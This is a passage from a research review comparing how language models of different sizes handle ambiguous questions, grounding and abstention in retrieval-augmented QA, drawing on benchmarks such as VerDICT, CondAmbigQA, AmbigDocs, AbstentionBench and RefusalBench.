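VerDICT gives the cleanest comparison because the length of the list changed little from model to model. The model also had to decide, for each passage, whether to write anything. Stronger models seem to be much better at that decision, which the other pipelines either don't require or combine with several other tasks.

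VerDICT may also make the 8B model look worse than another design would, because it gives the model 20 separate chances per question to write something unsupported, while RAC gives it one. The 8B model produced 1.45 ungrounded interpretations per question with VerDICT and only 0.15 with RAC, which is fewer than GPT-4o produced with VerDICT. But the 8B model also produced fewer supported interpretations with RAC, about 0.8 per question compared with 2.3 with VerDICT.

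### Does size matter most for unanswerable passages?

Lee and colleagues conclude that model size matters more for recognizing unanswerable passages than for reading answerable ones. This is true in absolute terms. Of every 100 interpretations from Llama 8B, about 38 were ungrounded, 5 had support but a wrong answer, and 57 were good. For GPT-4o, about 7 were ungrounded, 1 had support but a wrong answer, and 92 were good. Almost nine-tenths of the improvement therefore came from fewer ungrounded interpretations.

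The conclusion does not hold in relative terms. Wrong answers on answerable passages fell from 8% to 1%, a factor of eight, while the ungrounded share fell by a factor of 5.4. Lee and colleagues round to whole percentages, so the true factor for wrong answers could be anywhere from 5 to 17, but it is unlikely to be much smaller than 5.4.

The result is similar when measured in odds. The 8B model produced 1.6 supported interpretations for each ungrounded one, and GPT-4o produced 12.9. On answerable passages, the 8B model gave 11.5 right answers for each wrong one, and GPT-4o gave 99. Both ratios improved about eightfold. The stronger models seem to have improved about equally at both tasks, but the 8B model was already good at reading answerable passages, which left little room for improvement there.

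The absolute numbers matter more to someone building a search tool. Based on them, the main risk with a small model seems to be that it will write an interpretation when it should return "null".

The error analysis can't count cases where a model returns "null" for a passage that does contain an answer, because the judge then has no interpretation to assess. A model would therefore look better in this analysis if it simply returned "null" more often. That probably doesn't fully explain GPT-4o's result, since its grounded recall was slightly higher than the 8B model's (57.25 against 54.77). The 92%, 98% and 99% also refer to different sets of passages, because each covers only the passages for which that model wrote an interpretation.

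### Three models, one dataset and one judge

The 8B model produced about 3,600 interpretations of ASQA's 948 development questions, and GPT-4o produced about 3,000, so the gap of 31 percentage points between their error rates is far larger than the likely sampling error. The cause of the gap is less certain.

The unnamed judge model could have exaggerated the gap by missing a larger share of stronger models' ungrounded interpretations. But this would explain the whole gap only if the judge caught every ungrounded interpretation from the 8B model and missed 81% of those from GPT-4o. A milder bias is more plausible. If the judge missed 20% of the 8B model's ungrounded interpretations and 50% of GPT-4o's, the true shares would be about 48% and 14%, a fall by a factor of 3.4.

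All the questions also come from one dataset based on Wikipedia. A model that already knows who played each Weasley brother may more easily tell what a page about one of the actors can answer, so the stronger models' advantage could be smaller on private files.

The step from 8 to 70 billion parameters is the only one between models of known size, and even those two models come from different releases. Lee and colleagues did not test Llama 3.1 70B, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from size alone.

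### The Llama models on invented documents

Roig (2026) later tested 35 open models, including that missing model, in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* The test documents were generated by software from a database of invented facts. Because the database determines exactly what the documents contain, Roig could score the answers without a judge model.

Some questions had no answer in the documents. They were about either something that appeared nowhere in the collection or a detail missing from a particular document. The second type resembles asking what HP is when the only relevant file is a product list. Roig calls the error rate on these unanswerable questions the fabrication rate.

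The table gives results for collections of about 32,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Each model ran eight times at each of four temperature settings, which control how random its output is. The fabrication rate shown for each model is its lowest at any temperature.

| Model | Correct answers when one document had the answer | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.0% | 40.0% |
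| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.0% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95.1% | 26.5% |

These results are close to the opposite of what Lee and colleagues found. Both 70B models were much better than the 8B model at answering answerable questions, but neither fabricated less. Moving from Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.3 70B cut the ungrounded share by more than half with VerDICT, but slightly raised the fabrication rate in Roig's test.

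Fabrication rates also differed between releases of the same size. Llama 3.3 70B's rate was about 8 percentage points lower than Llama 3.1 70B's. The difference was larger for Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, whose rate was 57.4% in the original version and 25.3% in a later one. A change in training can therefore reduce this kind of error as much as the increase from 8 to 70 billion parameters did in Lee and colleagues' results.

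Roig concludes that a model's family predicts fabrication better than its size. The differences between families are large. GLM 4.5 fabricated 1.2% of the time, far less than any Llama model. But Roig overstates the similarity between Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 3.1 8B, because the larger model's rate was a third lower. Size also seemed to help up to a point among the original Qwen3 models. Fabrication fell from 57.4% at 4B to 27.5% at 8B and 20.6% at 14B, but was 21.0% at 32B.

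The two experiments may disagree because the tasks differ. VerDICT's model judged one short passage at a time, while Roig's models had to establish that something was missing from a long collection. Llama 3.3 70B may be good at the first task and poor at the second.

Results with longer collections are consistent with this. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B's fabrication rate rose to 53.9%. Llama 3.1 8B's fell to 32.2%, but its overall accuracy also fell, from 54.1% to 44.2%, so the lower rate may not mean it was better at recognizing missing information. If length is the reason, the benefit of size that Lee and colleagues found may depend on giving the model one passage at a time.

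### How small models use retrieved text

Llama 3.1 8B's 92% accuracy on answerable passages seems surprisingly high compared with the results in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*. In that study, models received a passage containing the answer to a question they had failed to answer from memory. The share of exactly correct answers was zero for a 360-million-parameter model, 10.0% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 12.8% for the 3B model and 14.6% for the 7B model.

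Most of the failures had little or no connection with the passage. When asked which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, the 3B model described the peninsula as a large body of water instead of answering Denmark. Refusals to answer made up 20% of failures for the 1.5B model, 7% for the 3B model and 24% for the 7B model, so their share did not fall steadily with size.

The two results are compatible because these models had to answer a fixed question, while VerDICT's model can write any interpretation the passage seems to answer. Lee and colleagues' 92% figure also excludes every passage from which the 8B model failed to produce a supported interpretation.

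The scores for the small Qwen models are probably too low because the study used compressed versions and required an exact match with the reference answer. Accepting longer and partial answers would raise the 7B model's score from 14.6% to about 21%. Some passages may also have contained the right words only incidentally, so a few of the refusals may have been correct.

*Noēsis* (2026), a retrieval system for small models that run on a user's own computer, avoids the problem by working out factual answers in advance, so the model only has to report the stated value. With this system, a 2B model reached factual parity, which suggests that the hard part for small models is finding the answer in ordinary prose.

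The format of the evidence may matter too. In *RSAT* (2026), small models reason over tables and cite their evidence in a structured format. Their faithfulness score, out of 1, rose from 0.480 for Llama 1B to 0.735 for the 3B model and 0.972 for the 8B model. Qwen models scored higher at small sizes, with 0.847 at about 1.5B and 0.946 at 3B, but scored about the same as Llama at 7B to 8B. An 8B model can therefore stay faithful to its evidence on some tasks, even though Llama 3.1 8B did poorly with VerDICT.

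*M4-RAG* (2025), a test that combines images and text from many cultures, found the largest gains from retrieval among models with fewer than 14 billion parameters. Larger models gained little or became less accurate, apparently because their knowledge was often better than what the search returned. This conflicts with the Qwen results, where ordinary retrieval reduced the accuracy of small models overall. Neither result measures grounding directly, since correct answers from memory also count towards accuracy.

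A larger model's knowledge can also interfere with how it reads a text. *When Less is More* (2026) trained Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with 0.6 to 90 billion parameters to compress texts for later reconstruction. The larger models more often replaced facts in the source with what they already knew. Compressing a text is a different task from interpreting a question, but the same tendency could lead a larger model to misread "HP" if a company used it in an unusual sense.

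### Stronger models from 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have replicated Lee and colleagues' comparison using newer models. The closest parallel is *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), which compares systems that answer legal questions from retrieved text. On one of its two datasets, CIVIL, the hallucination rate was 45.8% with Llama 3 8B and 8.3% with GPT-5, using the same keyword search. This 5.5-fold drop is nearly the same as the drop in VerDICT's ungrounded share. On the other dataset, GDPR, the highest rate was 48.3% (Llama 3 8B) and the lowest was 20.1% (GPT-5), but these two systems used different search methods. The GPT-based systems had lower rates even though their answers contained more claims.

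These figures, which describe answers rather than interpretations, show that a stronger model can reduce unsupported content by a similar factor on another task. They do not show that size is the reason, and OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-5's size.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) tests models on ambiguous questions with and without retrieved passages. Passages raised average accuracy from 46% to 55% on ambiguous questions and from 54% to 67% on clear ones. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet did best and Qwen 2.5 7B did worst, both with and without passages. The stronger models were already ahead without passages, so their higher scores with passages aren't evidence of better grounding.

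Newer models rarely fail when passages are plainly irrelevant. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) gave models five unrelated documents and checked whether they recognized that the documents didn't answer the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4 31B did so in more than 99% of cases, and GPT-5 nano in 94%. In the remaining cases, they answered from memory. But this test is easier than VerDICT's, where the search has selected passages that look relevant.

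Models still have difficulty with subtler flaws in the evidence. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) altered the wording of test cases to create specific flaws in the evidence and tested more than 30 models on them. On tasks with several documents, even frontier models were right less than half the time about whether to refuse. Neither larger model size nor extended reasoning improved performance, but training did.

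## Tests with a fixed set of passages: CondAmbigQA, AmbigDocs and Abg-CoQA

CondAmbigQA, AmbigDocs and Abg-CoQA give every model the same passages for a question, so differences between models come from how they read and what they write. In a full retrieval system, scores also depend on search. DIVA, for example, searches for the interpretations the model has guessed, so a stronger model may score higher only because it finds better passages.

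The reference answers in these three datasets come from the fixed set of passages, unlike the annotations in ASQA. However, the datasets' scores mostly measure agreement with a reference list, so they don't directly measure how many interpretations are ungrounded.

### Conditions, answers and citations in CondAmbigQA

Li and colleagues published the 2,000-question version of *CondAmbigQA* in November 2025, using questions from ASQA. One question is when the US left the gold standard. The country stopped converting dollars into gold domestically in 1933, dropped the legal requirement to back its currency with gold reserves in 1968, and ended international conversion in 1971. Each date is right if "leave" means the corresponding step. Li and colleagues call the context that makes an answer right a "condition". A condition serves the same purpose as an interpretation, but it is written as a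 statement about the circumstances rather than as a rewritten question.

Each question comes with fragments of Wikipedia and a list of conditions. Every condition has an answer and the fragments that support it. GPT-4o wrote the first drafts of these lists, and six doctoral students and research assistants reviewed them. The reviewers accepted 40% of the drafts without changes, and 85% after two more rounds of feedback.

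A model under test reads the question and the fragments, states up to five conditions, answers the question under each one and cites its sources. A judge model then compares the conditions and answers with the annotated ones and gives each a score from 0 to 1. The citation score needs no judge:

citation score = |C_M ∩ C_G| / |C_M|

C_M is the set of fragments the model cited, and C_G is the set the annotators cited. This score is a form of precision, and of the three scores it comes closest to measuring grounding. It is stricter than a test of support, because a model gets no credit for a fragment that supports its answer if the annotators didn't cite that fragment.

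| Model | Size | Condition score | Answer score | Citation score | Answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 0.552 | 0.558 | 0.875 | 1.74 |
| GLM4-plus | undisclosed | 0.302 | 0.420 | 0.441 | 2.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7B | 0.235 | 0.287 | 0.558 | 1.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7B | 0.245 | 0.293 | 0.501 | 2.28 |
| GLM4 | 9B | 0.231 | 0.290 | 0.320 | 2.99 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 0.232 | 0.252 | 0.306 | 2.85 |
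| Mistral | 7B | 0.196 | 0.231 | 0.263 | 3.00 |
| Gemma 2 | 9B | 0.170 | 0.203 | 0.217 | 2.06 |

The annotators listed an average of about 1.91 answers per question, so at least 9% of the questions must have only one annotated answer, even though the dataset is supposed to contain only ambiguous questions. GLM4-plus, GLM4 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B each gave about one more answer per question than the annotators. The fragments may have supported some of these extra answers, but their citations would still have counted as wrong.

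Other mistakes are clearer. The answer to "Which is bigger Kansas City or St. Louis?" depends on whether the user means the cities proper, where Kansas City is larger, or the metropolitan areas, where St. Louis is. Gemma 2 9B gave a condition about the influence of both cities in their metropolitan areas, which doesn't specify what "bigger" means. DeepSeek-R1 7B used a real reading, the metropolitan area, but gave the wrong city.

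### Do the results follow a scaling law?

An earlier version of the dataset had 200 questions with 20 fragments each. In their analysis of that version, Li and colleagues linked the lead of GPT-4o and GLM4-plus to scaling laws, formulas that predict how performance improves as models grow. That claim no longer appears in the main text for the larger version, although they still attribute the lead to "larger proprietary models".

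These eight models can't establish a scaling law, because the six open ones all have between 7 and 9 billion parameters and the sizes of the other two are undisclosed. Among the models of known size, the larger ones did not do better. Gemma 2 9B came last on all three scores, and GLM4 9B cited less accurately than Qwen 2.5 7B and DeepSeek-R1 7B. Even GLM4-plus had a lower citation score than Qwen 2.5 7B. The closest thing to a comparison within one family is between GLM4 9B and GLM4-plus, the stronger model, which did better on every score.

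The ranking of the small models also looks fragile. In the 200-question version, Gemma 2 9B had the highest answer and citation scores of the five open models instead of the lowest. The questions, prompts and citation formula all changed between the versions, so it is hard to tell which change caused the reversal.

The way the test was built also helps explain GPT-4o's large lead. GPT-4o screened the questions and drafted the annotations, so the test partly rewards a model for identifying the conditions that GPT-4o would identify. Human reviewers corrected the drafts, but they started from what GPT-4o had marked as ambiguous. The judge is a smaller concern because its scores correlated well with human ratings, though only on 20 examples.

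### What stating conditions changes

Li and colleagues also asked each model to answer from the same fragments without stating conditions. GPT-4o's answer score was only 0.26, slightly above GLM4 9B (0.24) and Llama 3.1 8B (0.23). When the models stated conditions first, GPT-4o rose to 0.56, GLM4 9B to 0.29 and Llama 3.1 8B to 0.25. GPT-4o therefore had a large lead over these two models only when it had to set out the readings first.

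Across the eight models, the average answer score rose from about 0.20 to 0.32. This is a gain of 11.75 points on a 100-point scale, or about 60% of the starting score, though Li and colleagues describe it as 11.75%. Supplying the annotated conditions added another 7.15 points, for a total of about 19. GPT-4o gained just one point from the annotated conditions, so its own conditions were nearly as useful. On ASQA itself, with 948 questions and a different set of passages, stating conditions raised GPT-4o's score from 0.374 to 0.471.

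Some of this gain probably comes from the format. The plain prompt asks for an answer without mentioning that there may be several. The judge, however, has instructions to penalize omissions heavily. A model that gives one correct date for the gold standard would lose marks for omitting the other two, whether or not it had noticed them.

The citation scores are more informative about grounding. When given the annotated conditions, GLM4-plus improved from 0.44 to 0.92, GLM4 9B from 0.32 to 0.80 and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.31 to 0.71, but Gemma 2 9B reached only 0.38. Most of these models could find the right fragment when told which reading to look for, but were much worse at working out which readings the fragments supported. The scores may slightly overstate this ability to find fragments, because an annotated condition summarizes the fragments it came from and is likely to share words with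 them.

### Merged answers in AmbigDocs

A model can also find every reading in its passages but mix them up. Lee, Ye and Choi built AmbigDocs in 2024 to measure this. They started from the Wikipedia pages that list different things with the same name. GPT-4, and later a smaller model trained on its output, wrote questions with different answers in two or more of the listed articles. AmbigDocs has 36,098 questions, with an average of 2.92 answers each. The researchers checked 100 questions by hand and found a fault in six.

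One question is which state Judge Day was born in. The documents describe three judges: Charles Bernard Day, born in Alabama; Edward William Day, born in Rhode Island; and William Louis Day, born in Ohio. A complete answer gives each man's name and state, and a partial answer does so for only one or two of them. "Judge Day was born in Ohio" counts as ambiguous, since a reader can't tell which judge it describes. A merged answer, such as "Judge Day was born in Alabama, Rhode Island, and Ohio", combines the three men into one person. A model may also give no answer.

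Software sorts the answers by looking for words from the names and the states, and its labels agreed well with human ones (a kappa of 0.83). The "merged" category is somewhat broader than the example suggests, because it also includes answers that identify one judge correctly and then give another judge's state without his name.

The table gives results for prompts that contained only documents with an answer, up to five per question. Lee, Ye and Choi tested each model with and without two worked examples of a complete answer. The rates without examples can be calculated from the changes they report.

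| Model | Complete, no examples | Merged, no examples | Complete, two examples | Merged, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 26.9% | 21.0% | 20.3% | 21.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.8% | 18.9% | 43.5% | 18.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 12.9% | 23.0% | 21.5% | 22.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.0% | 20.2% | 10.1% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4 | 38.9% | 21.0% | 58.6% | 12.8% |

Without examples, every model merged facts in about a fifth of its answers, and GPT-4 did so exactly as often as Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 13B gave less than half as many complete answers as the 7B model. Lee, Ye and Choi suggest that larger models contain more knowledge and may therefore favour particular entities or documents, but they did not test this.

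Showing the models two examples of the desired kind of answer cut GPT-4's merged answers by about two-fifths. GPT-4 could apparently tell the entities apart more often than it did without examples. The other models kept merging at nearly the same rate, though all except Llama 2 7B gave more complete answers.

Asked about Senator Grundy's time in the US Senate, Llama 2 7B described one senator who served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. The documents support both terms, but for two different people, Joseph Grundy and Felix Grundy. In every condition tested, at least 84% of the words in the models' answers also appeared in the documents, so a check for unsupported text would have found little wrong.

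The models scored much higher with one document at a time. Lee, Ye and Choi measured how much of each name and answer a reply contained, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 scored 0.82 with a single document and 0.47 with several, and Llama 2 13B scored 0.76 and 0.24. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because the single-document test is more lenient and accepts "Judge Day" in place of a full name. The direction of the difference still fits VerDICT's practice of reading each passage separately.

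Adding search results to the useful documents lowered GPT-4's score the most, from 0.47 to 0.36, while Llama 2 7B's fell only from 0.37 to 0.36. The weaker models' scores had less room to fall because they were already missing most of the answers.

All five models date from 2023 or earlier, so these rates may not describe current systems. But the later *CORG* results still showed no benefit from larger model size when models read all the passages together.

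### Rewarding a model for listing every reading

Worked examples got GPT-4 to separate its answers but helped the smaller models much less. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) instead trained a small model to write out each interpretation with its own answer. They used Abg-CoQA (Guo et al., 2021), in which each item has a passage, one or two earlier turns of a conversation about it, and a new question that may be ambiguous.

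In one item, the passage covers the history of Silesia, a region of Central Europe. The user has just asked when Bohemia ruled there and now asks, "What other state ruled it?" The annotated answers are Greater Moravia, which ruled before Bohemia; the early Polish state, which ruled after it; and the Holy Roman Empire, which held power in the 14th century.

Saparina and Lapata trained Qwen3 4B by reinforcement learning. For each question, the model reasons about what the user might mean and then lists up to five interpretations with answers. It makes 16 such attempts per question. The reward depends only on the answers, so nobody has to write model interpretations:

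reward for an ambiguous question = (1/|A|) · Σ sim(p, a)

reward for a clear question = (1/|P|) · Σ sim(p, a)

A is the set of annotated answers and P is the set of answers the model gave. The software pairs each of the model's answers *p* with at most one annotated answer *a* to maximize total similarity. The function sim measures word overlap from 0 to 1. On an ambiguous question, the reward is a form of recall, and extra answers don't lower it. On a clear question, it is a form of precision, so adding one wrong alternative to a right answer halves the reward.

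The trained model gave five answers to the Silesia question. Three match the annotators' list, for a precision of 3/5, and would earn it full or nearly full reward. The other two, the Piast duchy and the Austrian Habsburg Monarchy, both appear in the passage, and the Habsburgs did take over Silesia in 1526. Low precision on Abg-CoQA therefore doesn't imply that the interpretations are ungrounded, and neither reward depends on whether the passage supports them.

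The balance of clear and ambiguous questions in the training data strongly affected the results. Abg-CoQA has almost eight clear questions for every ambiguous one, so Saparina and Lapata repeated the ambiguous ones until they outnumbered the clear ones by three to one. Without this step, the model learned to favor giving a single answer. It found all the annotated answers for only 15.5% of ambiguous questions, compared with 61.0% when the ambiguous questions were repeated, but its precision was 81.3% instead of 53.5%.

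### A trained 4B model against an untrained 235B model

The untrained models in the table received the same instructions to reason about intent and list interpretations. "Thinking" marks versions that reason at length before they reply. The 235B models use about 22 billion of their parameters at a time. Recall and precision compare the model's answers with the annotated ones, and full coverage is the share of questions for which the model found every annotated answer.

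| Qwen3 model | Recall | Precision | Full coverage | Precision on clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 62.3% | 42.7% | 45.5% | 40.6% |
| 4B Thinking | 46.2% | 45.3% | 31.7% | 44.6% |
| 235B | 63.1% | 47.0% | 45.5% | 42.1% |
| 235B Thinking | 66.2% | 49.7% | 50.4% | 47.2% |
| 4B, trained by reinforcement learning | 78.1% | 53.5% | 61.0% | 40.7% |

On ambiguous questions, the trained 4B model did better than the largest untrained models on every measure. Its lead over 235B Thinking in full coverage is about 13 of the 123 ambiguous test questions, so the exact margin is uncertain. The 4B model also had the advantage of training on thousands of questions from the same dataset, from which it could pick up the annotators' habits.

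Size alone made little difference among the standard models. The 235B version has almost 60 times as many parameters as the 4B version, but its full coverage was the same and its precision was only 4.3 points higher. Among the Thinking models, the larger one had much higher recall, mainly because the smaller one's recall was so low. Saparina and Lapata found that Thinking models often kept to one interpretation.

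After training, the model still found ambiguity in clear questions. Its precision on them was the same as before training and lower than that of 235B Thinking. Saparina and Lapata accept this in exchange for coverage, arguing that in safety-critical uses a few extra interpretations are better than silently committing to a wrong one. That is reasonable when a user can scan a short list, but less convincing when a system acts on every interpretation or has to cite a source for each.

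Writing out the interpretations made the trained model more precise. Its precision was 53.5%, compared with 45.5% for a version trained to give only answers, and recall was similar. The untrained models showed no such benefit, and the standard 235B model was more precise when it gave only answers. These results are more mixed than CondAmbigQA's, where stating conditions raised every model's answer score.

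### Three kinds of error, and a harder test

Saparina and Lapata looked through the trained model's output for 30 ambiguous questions and describe three kinds of error, without giving counts:

- The model ignores something important from earlier in the conversation.
- It writes a valid interpretation but answers it wrongly, for instance with a fact about a different person.
- It writes an empty interpretation such as "The question is ambiguous", sometimes with the answer "Unknown".

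The empty interpretations come partly from the training data, because some examples list "Unknown" as a correct answer and the model learned to overuse it. A grounding check could easily miss cases when the model ignores a turn, since the passage may well answer the question the model substituted for the user's. Human annotators judged that 90% of interpretations matched the answers paired with them. They accepted a match even when the answer was wrong, and did not check whether the passage supported the interpretation or the answer.

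Saparina and Lapata compared their method with newer proprietary models only on Ambrosia, a dataset in which the model turns a request into a database query. "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget" needs one query if the budget applies to both genres and another if it applies only to thrillers. Every model receives the same description of the database, so the evidence is again fixed. A 4B model trained on Ambrosia found all the valid queries for 74.1% of ambiguous requests. The 235B model, which was not trained on Ambrosia, did so for 18.3%, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting for 16.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 14.5%.

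After the same training, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71.8%, slightly less than the 4B Qwen model. The advantage of training shrank on a different set of databases not used in training. There, the trained 4B model still had higher full coverage than the untrained 235B model (49.1% against 38.2%), but lower precision (58.2% against 63.2%).

More reasoning did not solve the problem for GPT-5.4. Between its lowest and highest reasoning settings, full coverage on Ambrosia rose from 8.4% to 16.0%, but precision fell from 53.2% to 45.7%.

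## Refusing to answer when the passages are not enough

VerDICT works only if the model returns "null" when a passage can't answer the question, and on ASQA the stronger models were much better at this. Larger models do better on some tests built to measure abstention but not on others, and some of the detailed results don't fit the papers' own conclusions about size.

### Sufficient and insufficient passages

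*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts questions by whether the retrieved text contains enough information to answer them. The text is sufficient if it supports a plausible answer, even one that differs from the reference answer. A running system can therefore apply the test without knowing the right answer.

If a question is ambiguous, the passages are sufficient only if they distinguish its readings and answer each one. For example, if the question is what sport Mia plays, passages about a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball are sufficient, because they answer the question whichever Mia the user means. For "What is HP?", a profile of Hewlett-Packard together with an engine manual would probably be sufficient, but a list of printers would not be.

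Joren and colleagues labelled 115 questions by hand, judging the passages sufficient for 63 and insufficient for 52. They made the set difficult by including passages that mention the right person or thing without answering the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which they then used to label larger datasets, matched the human labels 93% of the time. The table shows how five models did on the hand-labelled questions.

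| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
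| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

The first three models are the strongest. They did best when the passages were sufficient, but they were not consistently better or worse than the others when the passages were insufficient. In that case, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 21 of the 52 questions wrongly, while Gemini 1.5 Flash, the lighter model in the same family, answered 10 wrongly.

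Even a correct answer to one of these 52 questions is ungrounded, because the passages don't contain enough information to support it. Counting both correct and wrong answers, the share of the questions answered was 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 46% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 44% for Gemma 2 27B, 38% for GPT-4o and 27% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Stronger models have more to gain from answering when the passages are insufficient. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, GPT-4o correctly answered 61.4% of the questions with insufficient passages, compared with 10.1% for Gemma 2 27B. Joren and colleagues attribute most such correct answers to the models' memory, but some were lucky guesses about the intended reading of an ambiguous question or otherwise came from luck.

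Retrieved text also made models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. The mere presence of text may have made the models more confident. The prompt may also have contributed, because it had instructions to answer from the search results and finish with "The answer is:", but didn't mention declining.

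Training a model to say "I don't know" can make it abstain less and give more wrong answers. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples, a fifth of which had "I don't know" as the answer. On MuSiQue, the model's abstention rate fell from 11.8% to about 2%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to about 75%. Song and colleagues had more success with the much larger Trust-Align training set.

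Joren and colleagues got better results from a separate check. It combined the model's confidence with a label for whether the passages were sufficient, and withheld answers that scored below a threshold. Among the answers still given, this raised the share that were correct by up to 10%, depending on the model and dataset.

### AbstentionBench: model size and reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Some questions come with a text, such as a scientific paper, that lacks the answer, while others come with no text. A model can pass by saying that it doesn't know, asking for clarification or pointing out what is wrong with the question. Llama 3.1 8B judged the responses, and its judgments matched the labels on 88% of a hand-labelled sample.

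| Model | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74% | 68% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 75% | 51% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 79% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (Llama 3.3 70B with reasoning training) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 (Qwen 2.5 32B with reasoning training) | 80% | 43% |

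Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that model size has almost no effect on abstention. Across Meta's three Llama 3.1 models, a fiftyfold increase in parameters changed the abstention rate by only two points.

The larger model did abstain more often among the Tülu 3 models, which Kirichenko and colleagues included to study training. These also start from Meta's untuned Llama 3.1 models, and both sizes go through the same three stages of training. After every stage, the 70B version abstained 14 or 15 percentage points more often than the 8B version, whereas the gap between Meta's untuned models was only five points (49% against 44%). Size therefore seems to have helped under Tülu's training recipe but not under Meta's own, which brought the 8B model level with the 70B. However, Tülu's training data included examples from one of the benchmark's sources, and the larger model may have learned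 more from them.

Reasoning training had a larger effect. The paper reports that abstention fell by 24% on average, which matches a drop of 24 percentage points in the table. DeepSeek R1 Distill abstained 30% less often than the model it was built from, and s1.1 abstained 39% less often than its own base model. Both became more accurate on answerable questions. Tülu's last stage, a similar kind of training that rewards verifiably correct answers, lowered abstention by only one or two percentage points.

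The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a problem and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise describes reasoning models that show some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but don't abstain when it isn't. If this also happens when models answer from passages, a model could notice that a list of printers doesn't define HP and still write the interpretation.

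The benchmark separates questions where the supplied information lacks a necessary detail from questions where the user's intent is unclear. The second kind is closer to the ambiguity in "What is HP?" The paper's table of scores by question type covers only Llama 3.1 8B, which abstained on 69% of the questions with a missing detail and 82% of those with unclear intent, but only 53% of those based on a false premise.

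The first stage of Tülu's training made the 8B model abstain less when a detail was missing, although abstention improved on most other types of question. Kirichenko and colleagues also removed essential information from mathematics problems and found that reasoning training made models abstain less on them. The models often invented the missing information.

The judge is instructed to accept a response to an ambiguous question if it gives an answer for each possible reading, so the 82% for unclear intent does not measure grounding. A model that replied to "What is HP?" with Hewlett-Packard, horsepower and Harry Potter would pass even if the company's files mentioned none of them.

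### RefusalBench: one passage or ten

RefusalBench is closer to VerDICT because every question comes with passages and the prompt explicitly allows the model to decline. Muhamed and colleagues started with 100 questions, each paired with one Wikipedia passage, that all their frontier models could answer. They then had language models rewrite the question or passage to introduce a flaw, such as a contradiction, a missing fact or a second possible meaning. The model should still answer if the flaw is subtle, but decline if it is moderate or severe. This produced 1,600 test cases, and a second version has 1,506 cases with ten passages each, some irrelevant.

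The model must either answer or return a code for the reason it can't. Refusal accuracy counts only refusals with the right code, so models that scored below 50% on the ten-passage version may still have made the right decision at least half the time. With one passage, GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the cases where it should have, but it gave the right reason in only 54.1% of its refusals. It also refused 62.8% of the questions it should have answered.

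In VerDICT, a model doesn't have to give a reason for returning "null", and the flaw it has to notice is usually missing information. The frontier models were good at noticing missing information, with 76–98% accuracy on the single-passage version. They were worse at noticing ambiguity, which they often reported as missing information. GPT-4o scored 98.2% on missing information and below 52% on every other flaw. Confusing the two would do no harm in VerDICT if the passage really had no answer, since the model returns "null" either way.

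The effect of model size varies by family in the detailed results, although the abstract says that size doesn't improve performance. On the single-passage version, refusal accuracy was about three times as high for Llama 3.1 70B as for Llama 3.1 8B. For OLMo 2, it rose at every step from 5.1% at 1B to 19.3% at 32B. Only Qwen 1.5 showed no real benefit from scale, staying below 17% at every size from 0.5B to 72B.

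The Llama result is especially useful because the two models come from the same release, unlike the pair that Lee and colleagues compared. It still doesn't isolate the ability to know when to refuse, because the larger model may have been better at choosing the right code, or may have refused more often in general. More frequent refusal could explain why it gave slightly fewer correct answers to answerable questions. Among the frontier models, those that missed fewer necessary refusals also tended to make more unnecessary ones (correlation of −0.78).

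Letting Claude 4 Sonnet reason for longer, up to 4,096 tokens, raised its refusal accuracy by less than one point at best. Training on preferred and rejected responses improved OLMo 2's refusal accuracy at every size and more than tripled it at 7B.

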